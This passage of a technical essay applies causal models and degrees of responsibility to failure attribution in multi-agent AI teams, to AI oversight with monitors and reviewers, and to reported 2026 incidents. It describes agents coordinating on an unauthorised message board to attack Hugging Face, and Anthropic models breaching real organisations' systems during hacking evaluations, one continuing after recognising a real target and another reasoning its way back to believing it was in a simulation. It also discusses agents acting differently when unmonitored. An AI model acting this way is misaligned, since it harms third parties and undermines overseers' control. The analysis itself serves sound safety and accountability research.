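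The limit grows quickly with the number of parents and the length of the paths. With two parents per variable and paths of at most three steps, the outcome has at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 ancestors. With three parents and five steps, the limit is 363, which doesn't restrict a model of 20 variables. The longest paths in the paper's own test models had between five and ten steps, so the theorem doesn't explain the speed measured in those experiments.

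They timed the algorithm on random two-valued models of up to 20 variables, with 50 models per configuration and a ten-second limit. With at most three parents per variable, the median time at 20 variables was under a second. Their programs for the modified definition, the Beckers–Vennekens definition and counterfactual NESS all exceeded the limit beyond about 12 variables. The algorithm's advantage shrinks as variables get more parents, because nearly every variable is then an ancestor of the path.

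The comparison with the modified definition favours their own definition less than it appears to. Their program for the modified definition goes through sets of variables to check whether an event belongs to any joint cause, whereas their own definition covers only single events. Testing a single event under the modified definition takes at most 262,144 runs at this size, and a SAT solver would need far fewer.

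### Sampling instead of searching

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (September 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. In its example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Changing only her gender wouldn't get her the loan, because she would then fail the credit check, and changing only her credit wouldn't either. But if we hold fixed that she didn't fail a check, changing her gender does get her the loan. Her gender is therefore a cause under the modified definition, and her credit isn't.

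That definition requires only that some choice of frozen variables reveal the dependence. The new framework randomly draws the candidate causes, the frozen variables and the alternative values from distributions that the analyst chooses. For each draw, it estimates whether the outcome persists when the candidates keep their actual values and whether it changes when they take the alternative values. The score is the average over many draws. In Alice's case, gender scores higher than credit, but the order reverses if we never freeze any variables. The method needs a causal model that can simulate interventions, and the model can be noisy, have continuous variables or contain neural networks.

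On a synthetic model that included overdetermination, preemption and an irrelevant variable, the framework's scores agreed with Halpern's definition in all ten checks. In a second test, sampling and exact enumeration each had 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware as the size of the problem increased. Sampling still finished in time and identified causes well past the size at which enumeration became infeasible. The benchmark favoured sampling, because once freezing a set of variables revealed a cause, freezing more variables never hid it. Sampling only small sets therefore lost little accuracy.

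They also prove that, under certain conditions, an event's score is above zero if and only if the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. This result applies to the true score, which sampling only estimates. They acknowledge that the worst-case cost doesn't improve and that they have no general way to know in advance how many samples are enough. Suppose that only one of the 262,144 ways of freezing 18 variables shows that an event is a cause, and that we draw them with equal probability. Ten thousand draws would then miss it 96% of the time, so an event with an estimated score of zero could still be a cause.

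## Finding the responsible agent when a team of AI agents fails

Exact methods need equations or at least a simulator. A team of AI agents usually has neither, but it does produce a log of what each agent did at each step. In such a team, one language model might plan the work while another searches the web and a third writes code. When the team gives a wrong answer, developers want to know which agent to fix, and finding out by hand can mean reading a hundred steps. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate this search, which they call "failure attribution". Their methods take the log of a failed run and output the name of one agent and the number of one step.

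### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed the task and built Who&When, a benchmark that many later tools use. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems on questions from two existing tests of AI assistants. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had designed a separate system for each question, and the logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five specialised agents, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

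Under the benchmark's definition, an error is decisive if correcting it turns the failure into a success. We leave everything before the error as it was, replace the wrong action with a correct one, adjust the later steps and see whether the team succeeds. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. This is a but-for test, except that we can only replace the candidate action with a correct one.

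Three experts in AI agents spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. Each labelled a third of them, naming one agent and one step per log and giving a reason. They marked 15% to 30% of the labels as uncertain, discussed these until everyone agreed, and then checked each other's work.

This procedure involves reading and discussion but no reruns, so the labels match the but-for test only to the extent that the annotators judged it correctly. The written guidelines also differ slightly from the definition. If several agents made mistakes, the annotator picks the agent whose mistake was most serious, and then picks a step by that agent. If no agent made an obvious mistake, the annotator still has to pick an agent.

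Shaokun Zhang and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o, for the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half more likely to contain the mistake. The table averages their results over the two kinds of system, with and without access to the right answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
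|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The two figures people usually quote, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. The step figure is barely better than guessing, and reading the whole log at once does worse than guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step. But across all the Magentic-One runs, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which may be enough for someone deciding what to improve first.

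### Labels from replays

Hand-labelling 184 logs is slow, and training a specialised model takes far more labelled logs. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) get labels by replaying failed runs. A language model that has seen the right answer goes through each log from the beginning. At each step it proposes a small correction, and the team of agents continues from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as responsible for the failure.

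They also work in the other direction. They take a successful run, corrupt one step and let the team continue, and if it now fails, the corrupted step gets the label. Together the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six systems. A small model trained on this data, AgenTracer-8B, found the right step in 20.7% of the hand-designed system's runs in Who&When and in 37.3% of the others, without seeing the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general-purpose model, got 19.0% and 38.8%, so the training mainly made a small model about as good as a large one. (Before training, the small model got 3.5% and 5.6%.)

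The correction has to be small because almost any agent could have written the right answer to the user's question at almost any step. If we allow that as a correction, almost every step passes the but-for test. Bob's 100-digit code raised the same problem for the modified definition. Guibin Zhang and colleagues instruct the correcting model to repair the local error without revealing the solution, so the labels depend on how well the model follows that instruction.

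Other tools build a causal graph of the run first. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model divide the log into subtasks and record which steps used the output of which others. The model then works backwards from the failure. If a step received good inputs but produced a bad output, the error started there. If its inputs were already bad, the search moves upstream. Errors that the team later corrected don't count. The method, CHIEF, found the right agent in about 77% of runs on both parts of Who&When, and the right step in 29.3% of the hand-designed system's runs and 52.0% of the others. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher step accuracy than CHIEF on both parts, but also finds steps much harder to identify than agents.

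CHIEF uses the same definition of a decisive error as Who&When, but it has a language model judge what would have happened instead of rerunning the team. *DCFA* (2026) also prompts a model to assess whether an exchange would plausibly have occurred under a hypothetical change. This takes much less computation than a replay, and it is the only option if the team's actions had effects that nobody can undo. But the accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels that also came from reading logs, so they don't show whether correcting the chosen step would have saved the run.

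Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, report up to 36.2% accuracy in identifying the critical step. For each agent, they ask whether the task would have succeeded if that agent had performed normally, and multiply the improvement by a measure of the agent's importance. Their graph is harder to accept because it reverses the direction of data flow, on the principle that causes of poor performance run the other way. In their own example, though, one agent passes incomplete data to a second, whose analysis then fails, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data.

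### Two fatal errors in one run

All these tools rely on some form of the but-for test, so overdetermination should give them trouble. Suppose that a search agent downloads last year's sales file instead of this year's, and an analyst agent later adds up the wrong column. Let E₁ and E₂ be 1 if these errors occur and D be 1 if the team's answer is wrong. Either error is enough:

- D = E₁ ∨ E₂

This is the equation of the dry forest, so no single correction helps, and the definitions give the same verdicts as they did there. The tools differ from them and from each other:

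| Test | What it blames |
|---|---|
| But-for | nothing |
| Modified definition | the two errors together |
| Updated definition | each error |
| Replay with one correction, as in AgenTracer | nothing, so the run gets no label |
| Ma and colleagues' score | nobody, since neither agent alone improves the result |
| Who&When's definition, read literally | the search |
| Who&When's guidelines | whichever agent made the more serious mistake |

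Who&When's definition selects the search because it adjusts later steps "to ensure correctness". Correcting the search therefore corrects the sum too, whereas correcting the sum leaves the wrong file in place. But on this reading, a harmless slip can also be decisive. If the planner misspelt a name at the first step with no effect, we could correct the spelling and everything after it, and the task would succeed. Presumably the definition only means that later agents should respond to the correction, as they do in AgenTracer's replays. In that case, neither the search nor the sum is decisive.

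For a developer, as for the engineer repairing the website, the pair is the most useful answer. A single name does limited harm if the team is easy to rerun, because the developer can fix the search, see that the answer is still wrong and look for another error. "No cause" is worse, because it looks like a failure of the tool. AgenTracer leaves out the runs with more than one error, so a model trained on the rest gets little practice with such cases.

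It isn't clear how often this happens. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues report that several agents made mistakes in many of their runs, but not how many of those mistakes were fatal on their own. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking for a single culprit was a mistake. For that paper, three experts independently labelled every step of 289 failed runs and did not discuss their labels afterwards. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%.

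Overdetermination could explain some of this disagreement, but In and colleagues also find that analysts disagree about what the correct action was. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another thinks that starting with code is fine. A but-for test can't settle this, because we have to choose the correct action before we can run the test. In and colleagues also argue that language models looked bad at this task only because the benchmark allowed one right answer. When they scored models on ranking steps by how many experts blamed each step, the models did far better than chance. But they used newer models than GPT-4o and a different score, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new benchmark.

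### Replaying agents that behave randomly

Language models generate text partly at random, so a team can fail on one run and succeed on the next without any correction. The discussion so far has ignored this randomness by treating a replay as an experiment in which one step is changed and everything else follows from that change.

Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at the fifth step, but makes it in only 30% of runs. We correct something harmless at the first step and let the team continue. The fifth step runs again, and 70% of the time it goes well. When it does, the replay succeeds and we wrongly blame the first step. If we try the steps in order, replaying once from each, as AgenTracer's published procedure does, we reach the fifth step only if all four earlier replays fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The problem is much smaller when agents repeat their mistakes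 reliably, so the labels work best for errors that a system makes nearly every time.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by estimating how often the team fails when each step is redone. For each step, the tool keeps the earlier steps as they were, lets the agent choose again, and runs the team to the end, repeating this several times. An early step can seem important only because redoing it also redoes the step that mattered. The tool therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, because after that step the team can no longer avoid the failure by luck. In the example, it correctly blames the fifth step.

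When there are two fatal errors, the rule assigns the blame to the first. If the search agent chooses again, the analyst does too, and sometimes both get it right. If only the analyst chooses again, the team still has the wrong file and always fails. Shah's second method would share the blame equally. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, which average what each step adds over all the ways of keeping some steps and redoing others. Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each. The tests with known answers all used small artificial models, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how well it works on real teams.

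Averages over fresh runs measure how much a step matters in general, given what came before it, but actual causation concerns the run that happened. In a structural causal model, the random draws belong to the context, which an intervention doesn't change. A proper replay would therefore correct the first step and give the agent at the fifth step the same random draws as before, so that it would make the same mistake unless the correction affected it. Shah leaves this for later work, because it's hard to say what "the same draws" means once the conversation has changed.

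Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how to find the responsible agent in principle. They use a standard model in which several agents act in turn or together, each seeing only part of the situation. They rewrite every random choice as a fixed function of what the agent knows and a noise variable. The noise becomes part of the context, and counterfactual runs reuse it.

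Knowing how often an agent makes each choice doesn't determine these functions. Suppose that an agent answers correctly half the time, whether it receives message A or message B. It received A and answered wrongly, and we want to know whether it would have answered correctly after B. If a coin toss decides the answer and heads means "correct" for both messages, it would still have been wrong. If heads means "correct" after A but "wrong" after B, it would have been right. Both models predict the same frequencies, so we can't find out which one is right by rerunning the agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a family of models in which an agent's choice changes only if the intervention has made some alternative relatively more likely. This assumption is sensible, but the verdicts depend on it.

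### What the agents knew

Putting the agents' knowledge into the model also led Triantafyllou and colleagues to object to the existing definitions. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and always poisons it unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. No single action is a but-for cause, since without the first poisoning he would have poisoned the water at the second chance. If a set of actions can be a cause, the but-for test identifies the first poisoning together with his not poisoning the water the second time. The researchers find it odd to count that restraint as part of the cause. The modified definition avoids this by holding the restraint fixed, which leaves the first poisoning as the only cause.

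The modified definition does worse in another story. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in his wine, and an assassin who sees the choice will poison the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim lives if we hold the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, even though the assassin would have poisoned the water if the bodyguard had chosen the wine.

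Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test and divides it into a cause and a contingency. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would still have known the same things when it acted, and to the contingency if the agent would have known something different. In the first story, the assassin would have known at his second chance that the water was still clean, so his restraint is part of the contingency. In the second story, poisoning the wine passes the but-for test by itself, so no smallest set includes the bodyguard's choice.

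This works well for both stories, but it treats teams that share a log differently. If the analyst agent reads everything the search agent writes, correcting the search changes the analyst's input. The analyst's error then becomes part of the contingency, and the search error is the only cause. If the analyst never saw the search agent's messages, the two errors are a joint cause. More generally, if agents take turns and every agent's input includes all earlier actions, changing the earliest action in any set changes the input of all the later agents, so every cause is a single action. This agrees with Who&When's practice of blaming the earliest error, but it doesn't count the analyst's error as a cause even when the analyst would have added up the wrong column whatever the file contained.

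To see how often the definitions differ, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game between two teams of two. They looked for the causes of one team's failure to win in 50 games at each of five sizes. In six-round games, where the two agents took 12 actions in total, by their standard the modified definition wrongly included at least two of these actions in half of the games, and the but-for test wrongly included at least three. One five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 different pairs of a cause and a witness under their definition, even though they only looked for combinations of up to four actions.

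The game was small, and every agent's policy and all the noise were known, but nobody knows these for a team of language models. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the more promising branches first.

### Degrees of responsibility

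A list of 19 causes doesn't show how much each agent mattered. We can measure that with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, as we did for component faults. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it a but-for cause. An event that isn't a cause gets 0.

Their best-known example is a vote that a candidate wins by 11 to 0. No voter is a but-for cause of the victory. But if we pick any voter and move five of the other votes to the opponent, the result is 6–5 and that voter's vote is decisive. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote had been 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning side would have had a degree of 1.

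This counts changes in a contingency, but the modified definition doesn't allow the contingency to change any votes. Its causes of the 11–0 victory are sets of six voters, since switching six votes gives 5–6. For this definition, the formula becomes:

- degree of responsibility = 1/(|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of events in a cause that includes the one we're interested in, and |W| is the number of variables we hold fixed. If there are several such causes and witnesses, we use the smallest total. In the vote, |X| = 6 and |W| = 0, so the answer is still 1/6. Each of the two fatal errors gets 1/2. Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, but it also gets 1/2 because we have to hold one variable fixed to show that it is a cause.

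Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, whereas Shapley values divide a fixed total. The eleven voters' degrees, for example, add up to 11/6. A degree of 1/6 means that six changes would have been needed to alter the outcome, not that the voter bears a sixth of the blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a version of the degree of responsibility for agents. Because an agent often acts more than once, the numerator is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause instead of 1. They noticed that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being more determined. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only at the first chance has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because we have to hold his second action fixed. In the same way, an AI agent that would have kept trying until it did the damage would look less responsible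 than one that would have given up. They correct this by leaving an agent's own actions out when counting what we hold fixed, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

The choice of definition also affects these scores. Removing actions judged not to belong among the modified definition's causes greatly changed some agents' degrees of responsibility. With the but-for test included, the largest total changes ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the responsibility formula.

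### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

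Was any one of the 700 a cause of the break-in? Suppose, to begin with, that the agents were interchangeable and that the attack needed at least q of them. It would have failed only without 700 − q + 1 of them, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(701 − q):

| Agents needed | Is one agent a but-for cause? | Size of each cause (modified) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | yes | 1 | 1 |
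| 690 | no | 11 | 1/11 |
| 350 | no | 351 | 1/351 |
| 1 | no | 700 | 1/700 |

Each of the 700 is a cause in all four rows under the updated definition. Under the modified definition, each is a cause by itself in the first row and part of a cause in the others. The degree of responsibility depends only on q and varies by a factor of 700.

We know that 700 agents took part in the attack, but not how many were needed. To find out, someone would have to rerun the attack with fewer agents in a copy of the environment where it could do no harm, and repeat it many times because the results vary randomly. Without these reruns, an investigator can say that an agent took part but can't give its degree of responsibility.

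The other 500 agents also affect the degree of responsibility. Suppose the attack needed all 700 attackers, but any idle agent would have replaced a missing one. Removing one attacker would then not have stopped the attack. The modified definition still counts each attacker as a cause, because we can hold the 500 idle agents fixed at staying out, as they actually did. But holding 500 variables fixed lowers the degree from 1 to 1/501. The degree again depends on something that didn't happen in July, in this case whether idle agents would have stepped in, and only reruns or a close study of their reasoning could establish that.

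The agents may not have been interchangeable. If one agent supplied something the attack needed and no other agent would have supplied it, that agent was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, however many others took part. Conditions that all the agents shared can also be but-for causes. If the attack depended on the messages the agents exchanged, then the failure to isolate them was a but-for cause, even if no single agent was. Fixing that failure would be a better first step toward preventing another attack than focusing on any of the 700 agents.

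## Causes when an AI system fails and its oversight does not stop it

Besides isolating an AI agent, a company may run a monitor, which is a program that checks each command the agent issues, and employ a reviewer to decide about anything the monitor flags. If the agent does damage anyway, an investigation has to cover these safeguards as well as the agent.

Suppose an agent issues a command that destroys a company's customer records. The monitor misses it, so nobody asks the reviewer. The reviewer approves almost everything, and would have waved this command through too. Let X be 1 if the agent issues the command, M if the monitor misses it, R if the reviewer would approve it and D if the records are lost:

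- D = X ∧ (M ∨ R)

All four variables are 1. The agent's command is the only but-for cause, because improving just the monitor or just the reviewer would not have prevented the failure. A better monitor would have sent the command to a reviewer who would have approved it, while a stricter reviewer would never have seen the command. In fault-tree terms, there are two minimal cut sets, {X, M} and {X, R}, and every event in both sets occurred. The modified definition therefore adds the pair {M, R} as a cause, and the updated definition adds M and R as separate causes.

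This model leaves out what happened between the miss and the loss. Let U be 1 if the command passes unreviewed, and V be 1 if the reviewer sees it and waves it through:

- U = M
- V = R ∧ ¬U
- D = X ∧ (U ∨ V)

The actual values are U = 1 and V = 0. If we hold V at 0 and change M to 0, the records survive, so the monitor's miss is now a cause by itself. R is not part of any cause, because changing R has no effect while U is 1, and if we hold V at 0, any set of changes that brings U to 0 saves the records without a change to R.

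| Definition | Causes among X, M and R in the first model | The same, with U and V added |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | X | X |
| Modified | X; M and R together | X; M |
| Updated | X; M; R | X; M |

The change of variables cleared the reviewer, and it did so under both the modified and the updated definition.

The second model describes the incident better, and one can check in a log that no review took place. That model would be wrong for a system in which the monitor and the reviewer both look at every command and one approval is enough. In such a system V = R, both approvals actually happened, and {M, R} is a cause again.

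The investigator also needs to know less to use the second model, because M is a cause in it whatever the reviewer would have done. In the first model, M is a cause by itself if R = 0 but only part of a cause if R = 1, and R describes a decision that the reviewer never made.

### Repair and blame

According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a failure of oversight requires diagnosing both which property of the system failed and who must answer for it. In this case the two diagnoses need different models. An engineer who reads "the monitor's miss caused the loss" and fixes only the monitor will lose the records again the next time, when the reviewer approves the command. The pair {M, R} shows that fixing the monitor alone is not enough. The second model shows this only in the witness, which holds V at 0 and so hides the reviewer's approval.

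The second model is fairer for assigning blame, because nobody showed the reviewer the command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about verifiers, the components that check an agent's work. A verifier that was not assigned a check should not be held responsible just because it could have caught the error.

The reviewer may still deserve criticism for approving everything. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, keep that criticism separate from causation. Their system audits teams of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. For each participant, it reports four findings borrowed from negligence law: whether the participant had a duty, whether the participant breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. It can therefore report that a participant breached a duty but that the breach made no difference.

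To find causes, Du and Chen first discard any command whose effect never reached the outcome. They apply the modified definition to the rest, representing omissions, such as a missing order to halt, as separate variables. They then calculate each cause's degree of responsibility. In our case, the agent's command has degree 1. The monitor's miss has degree 1/2 in both models, because we have to change R along with it in the first and hold V fixed in the second. The reviewer's degree falls from 1/2 to 0 when we add U and V.

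Du and Chen rerun the incident before reporting any cause, and describe the result as a receipt showing that removing the cause would have averted the outcome. That description is too strong for the monitor's miss, because the records would survive in the rerun only if V were held at 0.

### Safeguards that could each have stopped the command

The overdetermination in the first model comes from how the safeguards fit together. Blocking the command takes both of them, since the monitor has to flag it and the reviewer has to refuse it. Suppose instead that the company has two monitors and that either can block a command by itself. With M₁ and M₂ for their misses:

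- D = X ∧ M₁ ∧ M₂

This case has the same structure as the damp forest, with a third condition. If all three variables are 1, changing any one of them saves the records, so the command and each miss are but-for causes. The but-for test and the three Halpern–Pearl definitions all agree, and adding variables for how the command got past each monitor doesn't change that. This is convenient for investigators because safeguards that can each block a command are also the safer design. If each safeguard fails independently on one destructive command in ten, two monitors in this arrangement let through 1% of such commands, while the monitor and the reviewer let through 19%.

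The 1% figure assumes that the failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this assumption can matter, using the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability is still 0.1, and the other nine techniques add no protection. The same arithmetic applies to monitors, although Dung and Mai wrote only about techniques for making AI systems safe in the first place, such as training on human feedback. They compared seven such techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that many techniques share failure conditions, though with notable variation.

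Suppose, then, that both monitors run on the same language model, which fails to recognise a certain kind of command as destructive. Let S be 1 if the model has this weakness:

- M₁ = S
- M₂ = S
- D = X ∧ M₁ ∧ M₂

S, X, M₁ and M₂ are all but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. If the investigator leaves S out of the model, the verdicts on the other three are the same as if the two monitors had missed the command by coincidence. No definition of actual causation could distinguish a shared weakness from coincidence here, because the two differ in how often the monitors fail together, and a single incident in which both failed is consistent with either. An investigator has to suspect a shared weakness before the model can include one. Testing both monitors on many other commands would be a more direct way to find it.

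A shared weakness changes the verdicts more when the failure is overdetermined. If the monitor and the reviewer in the original case rely on the same faulty summary of what the command does, then M = S and R = S. Neither the miss nor the reviewer's laxity is a but-for cause, but the faulty summary is, because correcting it makes the monitor flag the command and the reviewer refuse it. Preventing the failure then takes one repair instead of the two needed in the original case.

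Dung and Mai distinguish general failure conditions, which affect very different techniques, from specific ones, which affect a narrow family of techniques. Replacing one monitor with a different language model deals with a weakness specific to the first model. The replacement would not help if both models lacked the same information about what the command would do.

### Credit when nothing was attempted

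Most days no agent issues a destructive command. Does a working monitor then deserve credit for the records being safe? Let B be 1 if the monitor would block such a command:

- D = X ∧ ¬B

When X = 0 and B = 1, the monitor is like the antidote in unpoisoned coffee. It is a cause of the records' safety under the updated definition and part of a cause under the modified one, but it has no causal role once we add a variable for whether it actually blocks something.

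The verdict changes when the agent would have issued the command if nobody had been watching, so that X = ¬B. Removing the monitor then leads to the command and the loss, and the monitor is a but-for cause of the records' safety. The log contains no command and no block in either case, so telling the cases apart requires finding out how the agent behaves when it believes that nobody is monitoring it.

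Installing a monitor can deserve praise even when the monitor gets no causal credit for safe records. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure praise by how much an action improved the chances of a good outcome over a default action, as judged beforehand. If a destructive command has a 5% chance of occurring this year and the monitor would catch 90% of them, installing it raises the chance of safe records from 95% to 99.5%. The installer deserves praise for that 4.5-point improvement even if no command ever comes, provided that safety was the aim. An action that cost more than the default earns extra praise. But if every company routinely installs a monitor, installing one is the default, and the improvement over the default is zero.

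### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The company gives its own account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened. The tests were exercises against fictional targets, and the models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using.

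A simple model of one incident has six variables. Let N be 1 if the machines have internet access, C if nobody validates the connections beforehand, L if nobody monitors the logs in real time, G if the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models are off, A if the model attacks a real system and H if it gets in:

- H = N ∧ C ∧ L ∧ G ∧ A

This is the arrangement in which every safeguard could have stopped the damage. If the equation is right, all five conditions are but-for causes and the choice of definition doesn't matter. The question is how far the account supports the equation:

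| Condition | What Anthropic's account supports |
|---|---|
| Internet access | The models used an open path and did not deliberately try to escape, so without the connection they would presumably have reached nobody |
| No validation beforehand | Validation could have prevented the incidents, or at least made them less likely |
| No real-time monitoring | The same |
| Safeguards for released models off | They would have blocked the behaviour |
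| The model's attack | A but-for cause by definition, but how much it depended on the false prompt is unclear |

The false statement in the prompt is the hardest to classify. A model might attack a real system because it takes the system for a simulated one, or it might attack even though it knows better. Let T be 1 if the prompt denies that there is internet access, and J be 1 if the model would go ahead knowing that the target is real. If we assume that a truthful prompt would have let the model recognise real targets, then:

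- A = T ∨ J

This case has the same structure as the example of the monitor and the reviewer. The false statement is a but-for cause only if J = 0, and the three models involved seem to have differed on that.

Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. This suggests J = 1, in which case a truthful prompt would have changed nothing. But in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which it might not have done without the false prompt. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, which suggests J = 0. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. That also suggests J = 0, although its false belief came partly from its own reasoning. Anthropic says only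 that a truthful prompt might have changed the models' behaviour. Rerunning the tests in a sealed environment with a corrected prompt would give better evidence.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The causal model doesn't support ranking the causes this way, since the open connection and the attack are both but-for causes. The ranking has to come from a view about what each party should have done, and Anthropic accepts that at least one model's behaviour fell short. It also says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in line with the engineering practice of "blameless" reviews after an incident. That approach suits repair, but it leaves open who made the configuration error and whose job it was to check the connections.

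When Anthropic last updated the account, on August 3, Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR and had not yet managed to reach the third organisation. Anthropic also warns against concluding much from the fact that only the newest model stopped, because the three models faced different situations.

### Knowledge

A participant can cause harm without doing anything wrong. Du and Chen describe an insider who programs an agent to issue a harmful command whenever a colleague's routine message arrives, and to behave well otherwise. The colleague's message is a but-for cause of the harm. Their system therefore finds a participant culpable only if the participant also breached a duty.

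Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look instead at what the person could have expected. To find how blameworthy an action a is for an outcome, we compare it with each alternative a′:

1. Take the probability of the outcome if the person does a, and subtract its probability if the person does a′. If the result is negative, use 0.
2. If a′ would have cost more than a, multiply by (N − extra cost)/N. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N means that costs excuse less.
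3. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative.

Suppose that a destructive command has a 10% chance of occurring, and an engineer keeps a monitor that misses half of such commands when a better one would miss none. If the reviewer approves 10% of what the monitor flags, the chance of losing the records is 5.5% with the old monitor and 1% with the new one, so the engineer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.045. If the new monitor costs 2 units more and N is 10, the degree falls to 0.036. If the reviewer instead approves 90%, the chances are 9.5% and 9%. The reviewer's carelessness then reduces the engineer's degree of blameworthiness, before the discount for cost, from 0.045 to 0.005.

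In the extreme case, if an engineer is sure that the reviewer approves everything and the reviewer is sure that the monitor flags nothing, both are blameless, although together they could have prevented the loss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and dividing that blameworthiness among its members using degrees of responsibility, but they leave the details to further research.

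The probabilities can be those that a person should have had, rather than their own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use such probabilities for a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, even if the doctor honestly thinks it is safe. Similarly, whether believing that a test environment is sealed excuses someone depends on whether they ought to have checked.

This calculation doesn't use a definition of actual causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the modified definition to decide whether the person caused the outcome, which is a separate part of moral responsibility. They say another definition could replace it without affecting the rest of their account. That is true of blameworthiness, but a later paper shows that the choice of definition can change the final verdict on responsibility.

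### Responsibility when the harm was coming anyway

In 2023 Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposed that an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He takes the agent's control over its action for granted. For the causal condition he uses his counterfactual NESS definition. The condition about belief holds if, by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative would have either:

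- made the outcome less likely; or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

The second clause covers agents who know that the harm will happen regardless. If two assassins are each certain that the other will shoot, neither raises the probability of the victim's death, so nobody is responsible under a condition based only on that probability. Beckers finds this unacceptable. On his account, an AI agent that deletes a database is likewise responsible even if it knows that a standby would otherwise delete it, because the agent could have left the deletion to the standby.

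Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first, and one of his examples shows why. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. The assassin turns on his own switch, which guarantees the explosion. Because of the wiring, turning it on is a cause of the explosion only if the partner's switch stays off, and leaving it off would have been a cause only if the partner's switch was on. His choice therefore raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100% but lowers the chance that he is a cause of it from 60% to 40%. An AI system that only minimized its chance of being a cause of harm could make the same choice.

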